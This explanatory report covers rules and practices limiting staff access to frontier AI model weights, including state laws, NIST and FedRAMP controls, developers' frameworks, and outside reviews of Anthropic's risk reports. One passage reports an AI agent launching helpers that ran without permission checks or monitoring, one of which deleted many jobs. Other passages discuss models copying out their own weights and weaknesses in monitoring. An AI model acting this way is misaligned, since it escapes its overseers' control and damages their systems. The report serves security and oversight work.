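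METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how such a document might look. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based the first version mainly on the EU code and later added material for SB 53. In the summary of the August 2025 version, the developer commits to "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights" but sets no numerical limit. For models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, the developer makes a much stronger commitment, to security that meets RAND's SL3 goal. This requires stopping the attackers SL3 covers, but not necessarily adopting RAND's limits of 20, 50 and 100 people. METR says it doesn't believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

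Outsiders would have trouble finding out that a developer had broken its own access rules. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on managing serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. A security employee might be able to use this protection after finding that 30 people had access under a framework that allowed 20, but would have no clear violation to report if the framework set no limit.

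### Audits and proposals for a minimum standard

Illinois has added outside audits to this approach. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the state's act on July 6, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act closely follows the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

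The yearly audits start in 2028. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor gets unredacted versions of the published documents. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report. An auditor could therefore check a company's promised access limits against its actual list of permissions, but a company that made only a vague promise would still pass easily.

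The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with required transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This argument is stronger for rules on testing new models than for rules on access. Saltzer and Schroeder described least privilege in 1975, and a rule requiring unused permissions to be removed would probably not go out of date soon. A fixed limit on how many people have access might, since the right number depends on how staff use the weights.

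California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing. These are not yet law, and the announcement doesn't mention limits on access to weights. Any binding rule could also face a federal challenge. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws.

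### NIST's controls and FedRAMP

An auditor can also check a developer's permissions against a general security standard. The most widely used in the US is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Federal agencies have to apply it to their own systems, while private companies generally follow it by choice or because a contract requires it. Three of its controls bear directly on who can reach the weights:

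- AC-2, account management, requires an organization to name who may use each account and with what permissions, approve new accounts, review existing ones and disable those it no longer needs.
- AC-5, separation of duties, requires it to decide which duties different people must hold and to assign permissions accordingly.
- AC-6, least privilege, applies that rule to users and to programs acting for them.

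NIST leaves many of the details to each organization. AC-2, for example, requires reviews but lets the organization choose how often to do them. The invented developer in the earlier example could review access once a year and pass that part of the audit, even though about 11 people would have unneeded access at any one time. Australia's manual is stricter because it sets some of these numbers itself, such as the 45 days without use after which access must be disabled.

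A company that sells cloud services to US agencies may also have to meet FedRAMP's rules. In the 2026 edition, launched on June 24, an indicator called "Authorizing Just-in-Time" requires least privilege and just-in-time access for people and programs, with permissions that depend on both roles and attributes. FedRAMP links this indicator to AC-2, AC-5, AC-6 and several dozen other controls, but not to AC-3(2), NIST's control for approval by two people.

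The company must review this arrangement "persistently", but the indicator doesn't set a review interval or a maximum session length. A permission that lasts a week might therefore still count as just-in-time. A company that doesn't comply can lose its authorization, and with it the federal customers for that service.

FedRAMP assesses the particular service that agencies use. If a developer runs the same model for an agency and in its own research cluster, the cluster may fall outside the assessment. A customer should therefore ask whether the assessors checked every system that holds the weights.

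### The SL5 draft as a voluntary addition

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, so it lists only additions and changes. Organizations that already use the catalogue can see what is new, such as a requirement that two people approve critical operations on protected models. The overlay isn't complete, because a developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

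The draft comes from a nonprofit task force and is not binding. Its acknowledgments include the head of information security at OpenAI and the former head at Google DeepMind, with a note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. A developer could make the draft binding on itself in California by promising in its framework to follow it. The framework would have to name the version, because this draft is version 0.1 and the task force expects significant changes.

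### The requirements compared

| Text | Least privilege | Time limits on access | Reviews of access | Multi-party approval | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (voluntary) | Yes, for people and software | No | At least every six months | No | A limit for interfaces without hardening, but no number |
| SB 53 | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Only if promised | Only if promised | Only if promised | Only if promised |
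| RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Only if promised | Only if promised | Only if promised | Only if promised | Only if promised |
| NIST's AC-2, AC-5 and AC-6 | Yes | No session limit, but accounts end when no longer needed | Yes, at an interval the organization chooses | No, but some duties need different people | No |
| FedRAMP's 2026 indicator | Yes | Just-in-time, with no maximum length | Persistent, with no fixed interval | No | No |
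| SL5 draft (voluntary) | Builds on NIST's controls | Builds on NIST's controls | Yearly review of each position's sensitivity level | Yes, for critical operations | No maximum |

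## What AI developers have disclosed

No leading AI developer appears to have published how many of its staff can read its model weights. Anthropic has published the most about access to its weights, but it describes approval rules and sign-in checks, not how many people have access. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues recommended that developers report such numbers to regulators, and acknowledged that their advice on insider threats goes beyond current industry practice.

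The closest thing to a published count of people with access to model weights is a remark by an Anthropic employee in an online discussion in late 2025. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the company's cloud partners had authorized access to the weights, and thought that most people with such access worked at Anthropic. The remark is consistent with totals as different as 30 and 2,000 people.

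Anthropic publishes other figures about people. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) discloses that, for more than 90% of employees, an automated monitor checks some of their coding agents' work. In August the company disclosed that about 50,000 workers at outside vendors had used its models for almost a year without the filters that block dangerous biology answers. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer is withholding the number of people with access to its weights or has never counted them. In 2013, for example, the NSA didn't know how many privileged users it had.

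### Frameworks at six other developers

Most large developers have published a safety framework. They revise these frameworks often, so the date of each version matters. Many of the security measures in the frameworks apply only once a model reaches a certain level of capability.

OpenAI has reported some controls as already in place, including its multi-party approvals in 2024 and the cut in standing privileges in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 is more about goals. Delaney and colleagues quote its statement that safeguards need to withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. That version called for OpenAI to halt development of models at the top level, "Critical", until it had specified strong enough security controls. The framework set no limit on how many people could open the weights in the meantime.

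The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security that roughly matches RAND's levels, from SL2 for some dangerous capabilities to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. RAND's SL3 allows at most 20 people to copy the weights, but a company can aim for roughly that level of security without adopting the limit. Google uses temporary access for its production systems, but its description of this practice covers its services in general and doesn't show how many people can reach Gemini's weights.

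Meta has come closest to promising that only a small group will have access. Under its February 2025 framework, it would limit access to a high-risk model to a core research team, and access to a critical-risk model to "a small number of experts". Meta gave no figure for either group, and neither limit applies to less dangerous models.

In its framework from the same month, Microsoft promises to restrict the weights of high-risk models mostly to core research, safety and security teams. For critical-risk models, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on outgoing data, but says this requires further work.

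Amazon also published a framework that month. In it, Amazon promises extra security for models that cross a danger threshold and cites protections already built into its cloud. One is Nitro, a server design that Amazon says prevents its operators from reading customers' data. Nitro limits what data-center staff can reach, but it doesn't restrict what Amazon's AI researchers can do with the company's own models.

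xAI said in August 2025 that its security was already good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its model. Outsiders can't check this without knowing who has access or how the company tested its defenses.

### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it protected its weights with more than 100 security controls. One was two-party authorization for access to the weights. An appendix to the February 2026 risk report (section 7.8) describes ten of the controls and presents them as already in use. Besides two-party approval, hourly sign-ins and limits on outgoing data, they include these:

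- Employees' devices run only software that Anthropic has approved in advance.
- Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can sign in to systems containing weights.
- Cloud settings prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.
- Separate networks keep an attacker who breaks into a less sensitive system from moving on to a more sensitive one.

The cloud settings could prevent many stray copies, because they don't rely on staff remembering where they may save a file. But the appendix doesn't give the number of people who may request access, the rules for choosing approvers or how long access to the weights lasts after approval. In a footnote to the entry on two-party approval, Anthropic notes that it has removed some content for public safety, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule has exceptions.

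Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic says that staff who review commands written by its coding agents become less careful because they almost never see a malicious one. It thinks this review is weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. People who approve access to weights may have the same problem, although they probably see fewer requests and take each one more seriously.

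### Which insiders the controls should stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to security standards that depend on how dangerous its models are. The May 2025 version required the stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, to protect the weights against criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees, with one large exception.

The exception depends on a distinction between two kinds of insider. ASL-3 covers only "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights and can't request it. It doesn't cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access to such systems or can request it for a limited time.

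The policy distinguished sophisticated insiders from basic ones by their access rather than their skill. An ordinary researcher who could request a two-hour session was a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the sales department who couldn't request one was a basic insider. The policy also excluded insiders working for a foreign state, whatever access they had.

Under this definition, just-in-time access doesn't reduce the number of people ASL-3 isn't meant to stop. If the invented developer replaced its 60 researchers' standing access with the right to request sessions, all 60 would still count as sophisticated insiders. The number would fall only if some of them could no longer request sessions.

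Anthropic added the exception on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Some critics took the timing as a sign that the company hadn't been meeting its earlier standard. They also doubted that it could protect its weights well against criminals if it couldn't protect them from its own staff, because criminals often start by hacking an employee and using that person's access.

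As critics point out, malicious software on an employee's laptop can use an approved session. But requiring hardware keys and approved devices still stops many account thieves from opening one.

Anthropic kept the definition in February 2026 and said it would need to invest more in security to stop such insiders. By then it had dropped the lists of required controls from its policy because it found them too rigid. Outsiders now have to judge the company against broad goals, such as being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights.

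### The dispute over cloud partners

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its models, as Amazon and Google already did. A critic then argued publicly that Anthropic was breaking its own policy:

1. Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
2. Its weights run in ordinary data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop models of their own.
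3. With a senior executive's support, a team at one of these companies could get practically unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team could then extract the weights, because data centers generally lack the protections needed to prevent it.
5. Anthropic therefore couldn't stop an espionage team at one of its own cloud partners.

The critic complained that the policy promised more than Anthropic could deliver, but didn't expect a theft. The critic estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

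Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that ASL-3 protections covered all of its cloud environments without exception, but declined to discuss specific partners.

Another Anthropic employee argued that the scenario fell under the exception for sophisticated insiders, which would mean people at a cloud company can also count as insiders. The critic objected that the exception would then cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers of the policy had expected it to cover 50 to 100. If each person has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is about 10% for 100 people and 95% for 3,000.

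The employee then clarified that only people with authorized access to the weights counted as sophisticated insiders. Partners' staff who could reach the machines but had no such authorization were among the attackers ASL-3 should stop. The employee believed Anthropic was highly protected against such staff, but didn't know all the details of how it had checked its partners' security. Even after asking colleagues, the employee couldn't explain why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights" rather than to the weights themselves.

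Another participant in the discussion defended the cloud companies by citing Amazon's Nitro. The security company NCC Group had reviewed its design and found no gap that would let a cloud employee into customers' data. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have often broken such protections. Thiergart and colleagues' findings on confidential computing support the critic, since commercial products still excluded physical attacks in 2026. But a hardware weakness doesn't prove that a team could exploit it unnoticed in a guarded data center.

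The employee promised to push for clearer wording. The February 2026 risk report still lists corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 should stop, and it uses the same definition, which leaves unclear whether a partner's staff can be insiders. If they can, a full count of people with access to Anthropic's weights would have to include some who don't work there.

### The August 2026 risk report

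Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) treats weight security partly as a defense against the company's own models, listing it under "blocking interventions" alongside closed test environments and reviews of code changes.

The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the report's weight-security appendix, in which Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack, saying that no leading developer could yet stop them. Anthropic also listed ten controls, including two-party approval, but redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. A control with a small exception could therefore look the same in the public version as one that covers only half of the company's systems.

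Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to protect. Its models run on a growing number of machines from providers whose security varies, and the models are improving faster than its defenses. Blocking other ways to copy a model's abilities also makes stealing the weights more attractive. The variation among providers somewhat supports the concern about cloud partners, although it isn't evidence that any particular partner is insecure.

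The August report describes two incidents that a count of people with access to model weights would miss. In one, in April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them query several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. They didn't reach any weights, so the count would rightly exclude them, but someone could still have misused the models.

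In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helpers that ran without permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. A headcount would include at most one person here, even though several agents were using the cluster. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the helpers from skipping the checks.

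The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the amount of detail in Anthropic's report, some of which the company had no obligation to publish. But thezvi wasn't convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying out its own weights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

### Reporting counts to regulators

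Delaney and colleagues propose a way to report headcounts without publishing them. For each type of access to its highest-risk internal models, such as querying, fine-tuning and reaching the weights, a developer would describe its rules for who gets access and give approximate counts of the employees and contractors who have it. The developer would also include the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, and give a separate figure for people who can use versions with reduced safety filters.

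The developer would send these figures in a confidential annex, separate from its reporting on how its AI models behave, and would have to explain why it left out any count. Delaney and colleagues argue that a malicious insider could exploit details of access rules, monitoring and staff vetting, and note that companies rarely publish the results of security tests for the same reason.

They suggest updating the counts every three months, which fits the reporting schedule in the California and New York laws. A regulator could then see whether the number of people with access was growing. Neither law requires the counts, so a company could leave them out of its quarterly report.

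The proposal also needs a stricter definition of access. Before making any changes, the invented developer could have given four different answers:

| What the developer counts | People |
|---|---|
| Permission to read the storage bucket | 12 |
| Ability to reach the weights without anyone else's approval | 28 |
| Use of their access in the past 45 days | 67 |
| Any effective access, including indirect routes | 110 |

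If the developer reported 12 and a rival with the same arrangements reported 110, the regulator might wrongly conclude that the developer was much safer. The regulator should ask how many people have effective access and how many can act alone. It should also ask whether the figures include cloud partners' staff and people who can only request access.

Delaney and colleagues concede that reports can't replace technical safeguards, and that their value depends on whether regulators can assess them. An official who reads that 110 people have access needs to know whether they can copy the weights or only run functions with a small output. The official also needs some way to check the number, because a developer that has missed a route to its weights will unknowingly report too few people.

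### Secrecy and outside checking

Some details about access would help attackers much more than others. With a list of names, they would know whom to bribe or hack, and the approval rules would help them write a convincing request. A rounded count of the people with access would help them much less, since they would still have to find those people. Attackers could compare counts to find the developer with the most people to target, but customers and governments could use the same comparison to put pressure on that developer. Developers could publish a range, such as 20 to 50 people, and give regulators the exact figure.

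Redaction also does little to keep information from insiders. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* says the company shared the redacted passages with an internal testing team and with its technical employees more broadly. Those employees probably include many of the people who can request access to the weights. The redactions may still stop outside attackers. They can also keep details from AI models, and Anthropic left some weaknesses in its monitoring out of the August report so that they wouldn't appear in search results or training data.

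An outside reviewer can give the public some assurance by seeing the secrets and publishing a judgment without revealing them. Anthropic has used METR, the nonprofit evaluator, for this several times. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the sabotage report and reviewed a revised version from March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk of AI agents operating out of control inside the companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

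In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The hidden caveats on the weight controls could likewise leave readers of the public version too optimistic about those controls.

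The terms of that review limit how much it can prove. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but readers have to trust that Anthropic would also have allowed a harsher review to be published.

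Later terms gave the reviewers more freedom. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR researchers would get the same access to internal systems as employees. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the fact of the redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

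These two reviews covered misalignment and automated research, not staff access to weights, but the same method could work for access. A reviewer could rebuild the list of people with effective access, test a sample of the permissions and publish only whether the number of people was below a stated limit. The reviewer would need to see permissions, code and logs, but not the weights. Reviewers with employee-level accounts also belong on the developer's access graph, because an attacker could steal their accounts too.
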